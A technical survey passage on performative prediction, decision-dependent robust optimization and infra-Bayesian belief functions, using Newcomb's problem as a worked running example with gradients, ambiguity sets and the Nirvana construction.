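When people follow, they inflate the feature as far as they can, so the institution gives it little weight. When they lead, they inflate it less, because further inflation would make the institution discount it more.

The same reasoning applies to a repeated Newcomb's problem, also worked out here. If the predictor reads the agent's policy every day and the agent revises it once a year, the agent is the leader and does best by one-boxing. If those frequencies are swapped, the agent does best by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains, and a predictor that foresees this leaves that box empty.

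### The two parts of the gradient

The gradient of performative risk has one part for each place where θ appears in DPR(θ, θ). If p_θ(z) is the probability of the data point z under D(θ), then

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)].

The fixed-data term, E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], measures how the loss changes if the data stay as they are. The data-shift term, E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], measures how the loss changes when the data move but the model's answers stay the same. Because p_θ ∇log p_θ equals ∇p_θ, the logarithm lets us write the sum of ℓ∇p_θ over all data points as an average.

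In the running example with a perfect predictor, the fixed-data term is −1 because the agent gives up the transparent box more often, and the data-shift term is +10 because the opaque box is full more often. The table gives both terms for several earlier problems, calculated here as slopes of the average payoff (or, for the coin, of the negative of the loss).

| Problem | Fixed-data term | Data-shift term | Full slope |
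|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Newcomb's problem, α = 0.55 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Death in Damascus, staying with probability 0.3 | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Biased coin at its stable point | 0 | +0.044 | +0.044 |
| Tempting Button, as pushing becomes more likely | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Retraining uses only the fixed-data term, which can lead it away from the optimum. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), z is normally distributed around εθ and the loss is (z − θ)²/2. If ε is 2, the fixed-data term is −θ and the data-shift term is +2θ. The full slope is θ, so the risk is lowest at θ = 0, but retraining doubles θ in every round.

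Retraining can also converge to the worst model. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, z always equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models approach 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. The loss is strongly convex and ε is below γ/β, so retraining is guaranteed to converge.

### What a policy-gradient learner measures

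Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's probabilities directly, without first estimating the value of each action. Bell and colleagues leave these methods for future study, but a short calculation for the running example shows what the standard estimator measures. After each action, the learner multiplies the reward by the derivative of the logarithm of that action's probability. The derivative is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. Against a perfect predictor that reads the policy, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 1, so the estimate averages

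p · 10p · (1/p) − (1 − p)(10p + 1)/(1 − p) = −1.

This is only the fixed-data term. The estimator accounts for the effect of p on the agent's action but not on the box. A policy-gradient learner therefore drifts towards two-boxing, as a retrained model does.

If the predictor instead predicts the action itself with accuracy α, one-boxing earns 10α and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α. The same estimator then averages 20α − 11, which is the full derivative, because the effect on the box now passes through the action.

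The same failure occurs in the Tempting Button, where the environment simulates the agent whenever there is no button. The estimator averages +0.5 and leaves out the −1.5 from the simulated rounds, so it makes pushing more likely even though pushing lowers the average reward. This may explain why the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO did badly in the experiment by Alexander and colleagues.

### Estimating how the data respond

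One way to recover the data-shift term is to learn the response map first and then optimize against it. Miller and colleagues prove that this works for location families, in which

z = z₀ + Mθ.

Here z₀ is what the data would be without the model's influence, and M is an unknown matrix that describes that influence. In the two-stage method, the institution first deploys n randomly chosen models and estimates M by linear regression. It then deploys the model θ = 0 to collect n samples of z₀. With the estimate of M and these samples, it can simulate the data for any model, and it picks the model with the lowest simulated loss.

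If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters (d), the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk. General methods that use only the risk of each deployed model need about d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples versus 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the simulated credit market, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a general method hadn't fully converged after a million.

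An agent's conclusions depend heavily on the form it assumes for the map. In an example constructed for this report, an agent one-boxes 20% of the time in one trial and 80% in another, and finds the box full in 20% and 80% of rounds respectively. It fits the line q = p and correctly concludes that it should always one-box, a policy it has never tried. If the predictor instead fills the box only for agents who one-box more than 90% of the time, the box is empty in both trials, the fitted line is flat, and the agent wrongly concludes that it should two-box.

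*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which estimates the data-shift term during training instead of in a separate stage. The learner must know the type of distribution, such as a normal distribution with fixed variance, but not how its parameters depend on the model. The learner takes a few ordinary gradient steps, records how the distribution's parameters changed with the model, and estimates the data-shift term from the ratio of the change in those parameters to the change in the model. Izzo and colleagues prove that the method converges to approximately the optimum under further conditions on smoothness and estimation error.

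In Newcomb's problem, the only parameter to estimate is how often the box is full. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.05 and plays enough rounds to measure this frequency accurately (worked here). Its first step follows the fixed-data slope of −1 and lowers p to 0.45. The share of full boxes falls from 50% to 45%, so the agent infers that the share moves one for one with p. It therefore adds 10 to its slope, making it 9, which raises p to 0.9 and then to 1 on the next step. An agent that never varied its policy could not estimate this effect from its data.

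Both methods assume that the population has fully responded before the institution collects its data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extend their algorithm to populations that take time to adapt and whose current state also depends on earlier models.

Even with the full gradient, a learner can stop at a local optimum if the performative risk isn't convex. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β) and the map satisfies mixture dominance. Under this condition, every model's loss on the data produced by deploying a blend of two models is at most its loss on the same blend of the two models' datasets. This limit on ε is half the one for retraining. Newcomb's problem satisfies mixture dominance because the probability of a full box is linear in p, and its performative risk is a straight line. Any method that follows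 the full slope therefore reaches one-boxing.

### Treating whole models as options

A learner can also search for the optimum without knowing the form of the map. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it takes. One can treat each model as an option and its performative risk as the result, but Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, note that this wastes information. After deploying θ, the learner has a sample of D(θ), and since it knows the loss function, it can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on that sample. If the map is ε-sensitive, the true risk of θ′ can't be far from this figure:

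|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L_zε‖θ − θ′‖.

Their algorithm keeps a set of models that might still be optimal. It deploys models spread across this set and discards any model whose lowest possible risk is higher than the highest possible risk of some other model. It then repeats the process with a finer spread and more precise estimates. This lets it rule out whole regions of the set without deploying a model there.

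In the running example with a perfect predictor, L_z is 10 and ε is 1. Suppose the agent first deploys two-boxing and finds an empty box. With the box empty, a policy that one-boxes with probability θ′ would earn 1 − θ′, so its true value is at most

1 − θ′ + 10θ′ = 1 + 9θ′.

Always one-boxing might therefore earn as much as 10. The agent deploys that policy and earns 10. Every other policy earns at most 1 + 9θ′, which is less than 10, so two deployments are enough to identify the optimum. This calculation is the report's own and ignores sampling error.

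The algorithm needs the sensitivity ε as an input. If the agent set ε to 0, it would treat the box as a causal decision theorist does, concluding from the empty box that a policy θ′ is worth exactly 1 − θ′ and that two-boxing is best. If the response map jumps, no finite ε is large enough.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, even if the performative risk isn't convex, their algorithm's policy regret grows more slowly than the number of deployments T and its final model is nearly optimal. The final model's excess risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)). Here d measures how many dimensions the near-optimal models fill. To halve the excess, the learner needs 8 times as many deployments if d is 1 and 4,096 times as many if d is 10. A variant for location families avoids this exponential dependence on dimension.

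Learners that assign values to policies apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually finds that such a learner settles on the policy with the highest average payoff among those it considers. In the Tempting Button, it would learn never to push. But even an agent with two actions in each of 20 states has about a million deterministic policies. The learner could avoid trying each one by using a function that predicts a policy's value from the policy.

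### Optimal policies in performative reinforcement learning

Chen and Huang present the first polynomial-time method that provably converges to a performatively optimal policy in reinforcement learning. To estimate the full gradient, the learner compares the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it brings about, so the comparison automatically includes the data-shift term. In the running example, policies with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 earn 4.6 and 6.4, so the estimated slope is 1.8/0.2 = 9. The learner then uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards the policy that looks best according to the estimated gradient.

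Following the gradient leads only to a stationary policy, one that no small change would improve. To show that a stationary policy is also optimal, Chen and Huang add a bonus for randomness to the objective, equal to the policy's entropy times a weight λ. They assume that the environment changes smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. If λ is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy, every stationary policy is optimal for the objective with the bonus.

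This condition can require a very large λ. For a single-state Newcomb's problem with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and almost no weight on future rewards, λ would have to be about 5.1 (calculated here, with Euclidean distances). The policy that maximizes the objective with this bonus one-boxes only 54% of the time. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this problem the objective is concave for any positive λ, so a stationary policy is optimal even with a tiny bonus, and it then one-boxes almost always.

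### Commitment and time inconsistency

Economists describe the conflict in Newcomb's problem as time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), called a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when a government makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But once the houses are there, building dams is the best policy, and people who foresee this build the houses.

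The government corresponds to Newcomb's agent, and the people who might build correspond to the predictor. Before the predictor reads the policy, the agent does best to plan on one-boxing. Afterwards it does best to take both boxes, even though its goals haven't changed. Against a perfect predictor, an agent that can commit earns 10, while one that decides after the prediction earns 1. On this reading, two-boxing is right for an agent that can still choose freely, but a rational agent would pay up to 9 beforehand to give up that freedom.

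The Stackelberg formalism assumes the power to commit. PR(θ) is the loss of a model that somebody deploys and leaves in place, but minimizing it gives no reason to leave the model there. The assumption is often reasonable for a bank, since software keeps running until somebody replaces it. But to stay at the optimum, the bank may have to keep its model even when another would fit its data better. In the biased-coin example, retraining would lead a forecaster from the optimum back to the stable point.

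Newcomb's agent can commit by signing an enforceable contract or by running a program that nobody can alter after the predictor has read it. It could also one-box without a commitment device if its decision rule still recommended one-boxing after the prediction. A promise to one-box does not help on its own, because the predictor predicts what the agent will do when it is able to take both boxes.

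## Robust optimization when the set of possible distributions depends on the decision

The methods for finding a performative optimum work with one response map, which the leader either knows or estimates. Often the leader can only narrow the map down, for instance to a predictor that is right between 60% and 90% of the time. Operations researchers handle this kind of ignorance with distributionally robust optimization. The decision-maker lists the probability distributions it considers possible, without assigning probabilities among them. This list is the ambiguity set 𝒫. It then picks the decision x with the lowest worst-case expected loss:

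min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

Here ξ is the uncertain quantity, such as next month's demand, and h is the loss. Standard versions fix 𝒫 in advance. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, let it vary with the decision:

min over x of { f(x) + max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[h(x, ξ)] },

where f(x) is the part of the cost that involves no uncertainty.

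One application in their review is disaster relief. A planner can pay to reinforce roads before a disaster, which makes them less likely to fail, and afterward looks for the shortest route along the roads that survive. In an example constructed for this report, a road fails with probability between 10% and 30%, and a failure costs 100. Reinforcing the road costs 5 and lowers the range to between 5% and 10%. The worst-case expected cost is 30 without reinforcement and 5 + 10 = 15 with it, so the planner reinforces. If the planner instead used the range from 10% to 30% for both options, reinforcement would seem to raise the worst-case expected cost from 30 to 35, and no road would ever seem worth reinforcing.

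### Five kinds of ambiguity set

Luo and Mehrotra adapt five common types of set to depend on the decision:

- Simple moment sets put lower and upper bounds on the probability of each scenario and on averages such as mean demand.
- Mean and covariance sets keep the mean close to an estimate μ(x) and limit how widely the outcomes can spread around it.
- Wasserstein sets contain every distribution within a distance r(x) of a reference distribution. The distance is the one that defines ε-sensitivity in performative prediction.
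- φ-divergence sets also surround a reference distribution, but they limit how far the ratios between the new and the old probabilities can depart from 1.
- Kolmogorov–Smirnov sets limit the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions.

For the last three types, Luo and Mehrotra keep the reference distribution fixed and let only the size of the set depend on x. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) cites later work in which the reference distribution also depends on x.

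The set has to come from data or from assumptions. Luo and Mehrotra suggest making several trial decisions, collecting samples under each, and fitting a statistical model of how the bounds vary with x. Like a fitted response map, this model has to extrapolate to untried decisions, so the set it gives for one of them may leave out the true distribution.

### How duality removes the inner problem

The formula has a maximization inside a minimization, which is awkward to solve directly. Suppose that ξ can take only N values. A distribution is then a list of N probabilities, and for most of these sets the inner problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. Every linear program with a finite optimum has a dual with the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint of the original. The dual of a maximization is a minimization, so we can combine it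 with the outer problem into a single minimization over the decision and the dual variables, with finitely many constraints.

The running example is small enough to show this (worked here, with payoffs instead of losses, so the worst case is a minimum). Suppose the agent knows only that the box is full with probability at least l(p) when it one-boxes with probability p. A full box gives it 11 − p on average and an empty one 1 − p. The dual of the worst case is to maximize

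η + λ·l(p), subject to η + λ ≤ 11 − p, η ≤ 1 − p and λ ≥ 0.

There is one constraint for the full box and one for the empty box. The solution is η = 1 − p and λ = 10, which gives a guaranteed payoff of 1 − p + 10·l(p). The guaranteed payoff rises by λ for each unit increase in l(p), the lower bound on the probability that the box is full.

The term λ·l(p) also makes the combined problem hard. It is linear if l is a constant, but if l depends on the policy, the term multiplies two unknowns. Even the simplest case, λp, has a saddle-shaped graph, so a search that only makes small improvements can stop short of the best solution. A fixed ambiguity set avoids this if the loss is convex in x, because the expected loss is then convex for each distribution and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Luo and Mehrotra leave the non-convex problems to general-purpose global optimization and faster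 algorithms to future work. They also cite Nohadani and Sharma's result that a related robust problem is NP-hard even when the set has flat sides and depends affinely on the decision.

If ξ can take a continuum of values, the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov versions have infinitely many constraints. Luo and Mehrotra describe an algorithm that solves the problem with a few of these constraints, finds the constraint that the solution violates most, adds it and repeats. Under mild conditions, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

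### Three ambiguity sets for one predictor

The choice of set decides what a robust agent does in Newcomb's problem. The calculations in this part are the report's own. As before, the agent's average payoff against a policy-reading predictor of accuracy α is

V(p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α.

For a fixed p, accuracy is linear in α, so the worst accuracy over a range of α is always at one end of the range.

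| What the agent assumes | Worst-case payoff of policy p | Best policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box may be full with any probability, whatever the policy | 1 − p | Always two-box | 1 |
| Accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9 | The smaller of 7p + 2 and 5 + p | Always one-box | 6 |
| Accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9 | The smaller of 7p + 2 and 6 − p | One-box half the time | 5.5 |

In the first case, the worst possibility is an empty opaque box, and two-boxing at least secures the transparent one. Narrowing the range of probabilities would not change the decision, because if the lowest possible probability of a full box is a fixed number m, the guarantee is 10m + 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.

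In the second case, an agent that mostly two-boxes earns less as the predictor's accuracy rises, while one that mostly one-boxes earns more. Always one-boxing earns 6 even at an accuracy of 0.6, and no other policy guarantees as much.

The third range extends below 0.55, the accuracy under which two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Always one-boxing now guarantees an average of only 5, because the predictor might be guessing. An agent that one-boxes with probability 1/2 finds a full box half the time, so it averages 5.5 at every accuracy. But an agent that considered all accuracies from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely would always one-box and expect 7, which is 1.5 more than randomizing gives.

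Randomizing helps because a single unknown accuracy applies to both actions. Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts the action itself, and that its accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers can vary independently between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing then earns at least 5 and two-boxing at least 2. One-boxing with probability p guarantees only 5p + 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the agent should always one-box.

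Pooling the distributions that could arise under any policy can lower the expected payoff an agent can guarantee itself. If the predictor's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9, the pooled probability of a full box runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The pooled set is certain to contain the true distribution, but it no longer depends on the policy, so the agent two-boxes and guarantees itself an expected payoff of 2. With a separate set for each policy, it would one-box and guarantee itself 6.

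### What modelling the dependence is worth

Rahimian and Mehrotra measure this difference on two business problems. In the first, a retailer sets prices and stock levels for several products. Raising one product's price lowers its average demand and raises demand for similar products. In the second, a company chooses where to open facilities, and demand depends on which sites it opens. For each problem, they compare an ambiguity set that changes with the decision to a fixed one, and test the resulting decisions on new simulated demand.

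| | Pricing and stocking | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Problem used to test the decisions | 3 products | 10 possible sites, 20 customers, 5 sites to open |
| Average improvement in cost on new data | Up to 11% | Up to 7% |
| Computing time relative to a fixed set | 2 to 25 times | 2 to 12 times |

The model whose set depends on the decision tended to predict higher costs than the model with a fixed set, but its predictions were more accurate. The gap between predicted and actual cost, which Rahimian and Mehrotra call postdecision disappointment, was up to 65% smaller.

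The advantage generally grew with the effect of the decision on average demand. In the pricing problem, the effect of prices on the spread of demand made little difference. The advantage could shrink when demand was very variable or the sets allowed a very wide spread, because both models then led to similar decisions that protected against extreme demand. Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem if the range of accuracies is 0 to 1 (calculated here). The robust agent then one-boxes half the time, which guarantees an expected payoff of 5.5, and it would do the same for any narrower range with 0.55 strictly inside it.

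These percentages probably overstate the benefit of letting the set depend on the decision. The simulated demand responded to decisions according to the same formula that the decision-dependent model used, so the tests show how much worse the results are when a model ignores a known effect, but not what happens when the modeller gets the effect wrong. Rahimian and Mehrotra also made remote facility sites more attractive to customers, partly so that the two models would lead to different site choices.

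The computing-time ratios of 2 to 12 for facility location come from solving both models with the same decomposition algorithm. For fixed sets, a commercial solver was much faster than that algorithm. On the largest problems, with 20 sites, 40 customers and 500 demand scenarios, the solver took about 70 seconds on average for the fixed-set model. The decomposition algorithm took about two hours for the decision-dependent model, and the commercial solver finished none of that model's five instances within its four-hour limit. When each model is solved by its faster method, the ratio is about 100 (calculated here).

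### When the response map itself is uncertain

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Lin and Zrnic generalize the method of estimating a response map and then optimizing against it. The learner starts with a family of candidate maps, which Lin and Zrnic call a "distribution atlas", and picks the one that best fits its data. They argue that the result is still reasonably good if the chosen map is only slightly wrong.

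Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, prepare for larger errors. A lender may misjudge what it costs applicants to change their features, for example, or fit a map to a whole population and then apply it to a minority that responds differently. Xue and Sun start from a best guess D, the nominal map, and consider every map D̃ that satisfies

KL(D̃(θ) ‖ D(θ)) ≤ ρ for every model θ.

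KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a φ-divergence that averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The learner chooses a larger radius ρ when it trusts its guess less. The robust performative risk of θ is its highest expected loss across these maps, and the robust optimum is the model that minimizes this risk. If the true map is in the collection, a model's true performative risk can't exceed its robust risk.

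Because the condition applies to each θ separately, the worst map for one model places no restriction on the worst map for another. Xue and Sun's collection of maps therefore amounts to a decision-dependent ambiguity set, a ball of fixed size around a reference distribution that moves with θ. Duality again removes the inner problem, this time leaving a single extra variable μ:

robust risk of θ = min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ log E[exp(ℓ(z; θ)/μ)] + μρ }, where z ~ D(θ).

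The exponential gives extra weight to data points with high losses, and a smaller μ makes the weighting more extreme. A learner can alternate between adjusting μ and θ, using any existing method for finding a performative optimum to adjust θ.

In one of Xue and Sun's examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θz, and z is normally distributed with mean f(θ) and variance σ². The robust risk is the ordinary performative risk plus √(2ρσ²)·|θ|, so allowing for error in the distribution map penalizes models far from zero. With f(θ) = θ + 1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.125, the ordinary optimum is −0.5 and the robust one is −0.25 (calculated here). Compared with the ordinary optimum, the robust one has a risk 0.0625 higher if the nominal map is right and 0.0625 lower in the worst case.

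In Newcomb's problem (also worked out for this report), an agent using this method one-boxes over a wide range of ρ. With a nominal accuracy of 0.9 and ρ = 0.154, the chance of a full box could be as low as 0.7 if the agent always one-boxes, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 7. If it always two-boxes, the box could be certain to be empty, which guarantees only 1. Two-boxing has the better guarantee only when ρ exceeds about 1.76, because the chance of a full box for a one-boxer could then fall below 0.1.

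If the nominal map assumes a perfect predictor, it gives an empty box zero probability when the agent always one-boxes. No distribution at a finite KL divergence from the reference distribution can give positive probability to an outcome the reference rules out, so one-boxing keeps its guarantee of 10 however large ρ is. The agent therefore has no protection against the one error it should worry about, that the predictor is sometimes wrong.

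Xue and Sun also bound how far each solution falls short of the true optimum. The bound for the ordinary optimum depends on the nominal map's largest error across models, while the bound for the robust optimum depends on ρ and on how variable the loss is at the true optimum. They caution that both upper bounds may be loose. In their experiments, the robust solution did about as well as the ordinary one when the nominal map was nearly right, and could do substantially better when the error was moderate or large.

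### Retraining against the worst case

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an ambiguity set for a different purpose, to reduce a model's loss on small groups, which can be high even when its average loss is low. Minimizing the worst-case loss over distributions near the data gives more weight to the people the model currently gets wrong, and the lender doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. They repeat this robust training after every deployment, on the data that resulted from deploying the last model.

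The procedure provably converges to a single robustly stable model if ωε < γ/β. This is the condition for ordinary retraining with an extra factor, ω, which limits how much further the worst-case distribution can move than the data distribution. On the Kaggle credit data that Perdomo and colleagues used, robust and ordinary retraining both converged at ε = 0.01, and neither did at ε = 100.

The fairness experiment used artificial data in which 80% of people belonged to one group and 20% to another. A linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly within either group but not in both at once. The accuracies after 30 rounds were as follows.

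| | Ordinary, ε = 0.01 | Robust, ε = 0.01 | Ordinary, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.893 | 0.687 | 0.898 | 0.738 |
| Minority | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Everyone | 0.834 | 0.684 | 0.838 | 0.725 |

Robust training nearly equalized performance between the groups, mostly by making the model worse for the majority. At ε = 0.01, the minority gained 13 percentage points and the majority lost about 21. The data were built to force a trade-off, so the size of these changes is weak evidence about real lending.

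*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls the smoothness and sensitivity assumptions behind the convergence theorem unrealistic. It also objects that the φ-divergence set excludes every continuous distribution, so it may not contain the true one. Xue and Sun add that this line of work does not guarantee that a robustly stable model is close to an ordinary stable point or to a performative optimum.

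In Newcomb's problem, robust retraining leads to two-boxing (derived here). In each round, the agent builds an ambiguity set around the latest frequency of full boxes and keeps it fixed while choosing a policy. The worst case in the set is some fixed probability m, so the agent maximizes 10m + 1 − p, where p is its probability of one-boxing. It therefore two-boxes after one round, whatever the size of the set. Xue and Sun's agent one-boxes with the same kind of set because the set changes with each policy it considers.

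### Later decisions and new observations

All the models with a moving set use a map from decisions to sets of distributions, and most cover only one or two decisions. In Luo and Mehrotra's two-stage version, the decision-maker chooses x, learns ξ, and then takes the second action with the lowest cost. For example, a company might build warehouses first and plan deliveries once it knows the demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra cite a paper by Yu and Shen (2022) that extends a facility location problem of this kind to many stages.

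The two-stage form is limited for Newcomb-like problems because the distribution of ξ depends on x alone, and the second action is always the best one after ξ is known. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that left its answer to the second stage would see that the coin had landed tails and refuse to pay. To let Omega respond to the answer, the modeller has to make the answer part of x, as a plan that the agent cannot revise after seeing the coin. With long histories, x becomes an entire policy, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly.

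These models also usually lack a rule for revising the set. Suppose an agent that thinks the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9 always one-boxes for 100 rounds and finds 90 full boxes. The agent could reasonably discard the lowest accuracies and stop hedging, but the optimization doesn't specify which ones to discard. Revision is harder with Xue and Sun's collection, because each model has its own ball of distributions and data from one deployment place no limits on the others. In practice, the modeller estimates a new set and solves the problem again. Luo and Mehrotra mention a 2012 study that gives conditions for this cycle to converge when a retailer re-estimates demand between decisions. Infra-Bayesian belief functions also map policies to sets, but the sets are over whole histories and come with an update rule.

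## How infra-Bayesianism turns policy dependence into a worst case

Robust optimization prepares for the worst distribution in a set because the true one is unknown. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) applied the same idea to learning agents when they introduced infra-Bayesianism in their 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They developed it to handle nonrealizability, which occurs when an agent's true environment is not among its hypotheses.

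A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. That assumption fails when the agent is part of the world it models. As Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent itself. The agent is therefore too complex for its own hypothesis space. An environment with a predictor that simulates the agent is too complex for the same reason.

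### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some property of the environment and leaves the rest open. In the simplest case, it is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, known in robust optimization as an ambiguity set. The agent scores each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary called Murphy chose the distribution.

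In an example constructed for this report, a machine prints a 0 or a 1 in every round. It always prints 0 in even-numbered rounds, but its output in odd-numbered rounds depends on a calculation too long for the agent to carry out. The agent can bet on the next digit, winning or losing 1, or sit the round out. It has no hypothesis that fully describes the machine, but it can use the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered digits are 0. Betting on 0 in even rounds and sitting out the others earns an average of 1/2 per round under every distribution in this set, and no other policy guarantees more.

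An agent can assign prior probabilities to many such hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel prove that if any policy can learn a family of hypotheses, so can a policy that is optimal for a prior over that family. As the agent puts more weight on the distant future, its reward comes to at least match what it can guarantee under each true hypothesis. Kosoy cites this guarantee as the reason to plan for the worst case, since planning for the best case would provide no comparable one.

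### Weights, offsets and belief functions

Kosoy and Appel also use sets whose members carry more information than a probability distribution. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. Neither λ nor b can be negative. The value of a utility function U under an a-measure is

λE_μ[U] + b.

The weight is how much the agent cares about what happens under μ, or the probability that it is in that situation. The offset is utility the agent gets regardless. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads and the agent is about to play a game, but on tails it would have received 4. Seen from before the toss, the game has a weight of 1/2 and the tails branch contributes an offset of 2, so an action that earns 10 in the game is worth 1/2 × 10 + 2 = 7. The offset makes no difference to which action is best when there is only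 one a-measure, but when there are several, it affects which a-measure Murphy picks, because he avoids those with large offsets.

A belief function Θ assigns each policy π a set Θ(π) of a-measures over the histories that π can produce. A history is a whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent solves

max over π of min over (λμ, b) in Θ(π) of { λE_μ[U] + b }.

This closely resembles the decision-dependent problem of Luo and Mehrotra, and the parts correspond as follows.

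| Decision-dependent robust optimization | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| Decision x | Policy π |
| Ambiguity set 𝒫(x) | Set of a-measures Θ(π) |
| Uncertain quantity ξ | Whole history |
| Loss h | Utility U, with the sign reversed |
| Cost f(x), the same for every distribution | Offset b, which can differ between members |
| Every distribution has total probability 1 | Weight λ can differ between members |

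If every weight is 1 and every offset is 0, the two problems are the same apart from the sign.

Kosoy and Appel add conditions on how the sets for different policies relate to each other. One limits how much the agent's policy in the distant future can affect the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. It rules out a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because a change of policy in the millionth round would then change what happens today. Without this condition, there might be no optimal policy.

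Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a belief function by copying the response map into Θ. With a perfect predictor, Θ contains only a full box for one-boxing and only an empty box for two-boxing, so the agent compares a payoff of 10 with a payoff of 1. Kosoy and Appel also want to represent the problem as a set of ordinary environments, which react only to actions, because reinforcement learning theory normally deals with such environments.

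### The Nirvana construction

The obvious set has one environment with a full box and one with an empty box. An agent with this set two-boxes, as it did with the pooled ambiguity sets of robust optimization. Kosoy and Appel avoid this result by adding Nirvana, an imagined observation that brings infinite reward and ends the history. The construction has four steps:

1. Take the policy-dependent environment and hard-code a policy π̂ into it. The resulting environment treats the agent as if it followed π̂, whatever the agent's real policy is.
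2. Do this for every possible policy, and collect the resulting environments in a set.
3. Add a rule to each environment that Nirvana follows as soon as the agent takes an action that π̂ would not take.
4. Score each policy by the worst environment in the set.

Policies are deterministic in this theory, so the running example has only two. (An agent can randomize only by acting on a random signal from the environment.) With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

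| | Environment built for a one-boxer (full box) | Environment built for a two-boxer (empty box) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

If the agent one-boxes, Murphy chooses the full box, because with the empty box the agent would contradict the hard-coded policy and receive an infinite reward. If the agent two-boxes, Murphy chooses the empty box for the same reason. One-boxing therefore guarantees a reward of 10 and two-boxing guarantees 1, so the agent one-boxes. The set of environments is the same for both policies, so the dependence on the policy comes entirely from Murphy's choice.

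Kosoy and Appel require every hypothesis to give Murphy a way to avoid Nirvana whatever the agent's policy, so the agent never reaches Nirvana and has no reason to pursue it.

The construction also works for a predictor that makes mistakes (calculated here). If the predictor's accuracy is α, the environment built for a one-boxer fills the box with probability α, and the one built for a two-boxer fills it with probability 1 − α. One-boxing guarantees an expected payoff of 10α and two-boxing guarantees 11 − 10α, so the agent switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at α = 0.55, as before. A one-boxer who finds the box empty doesn't go to Nirvana if the environment was built for its policy and the predictor made a mistake.

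### How large the reward has to be

An infinite reward makes Murphy avoid even a tiny chance of Nirvana, but it also complicates the mathematics. Suppose instead that Nirvana is worth a finite amount N. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing then guarantees the smaller of 10 and N, and two-boxing guarantees the smaller of 1 and N (the calculations with N are this report's own).

| Value of Nirvana | One-boxing guarantees | Two-boxing guarantees |
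|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 10 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes whenever N is above 1, but N must be at least 10 for the agent to value one-boxing correctly.

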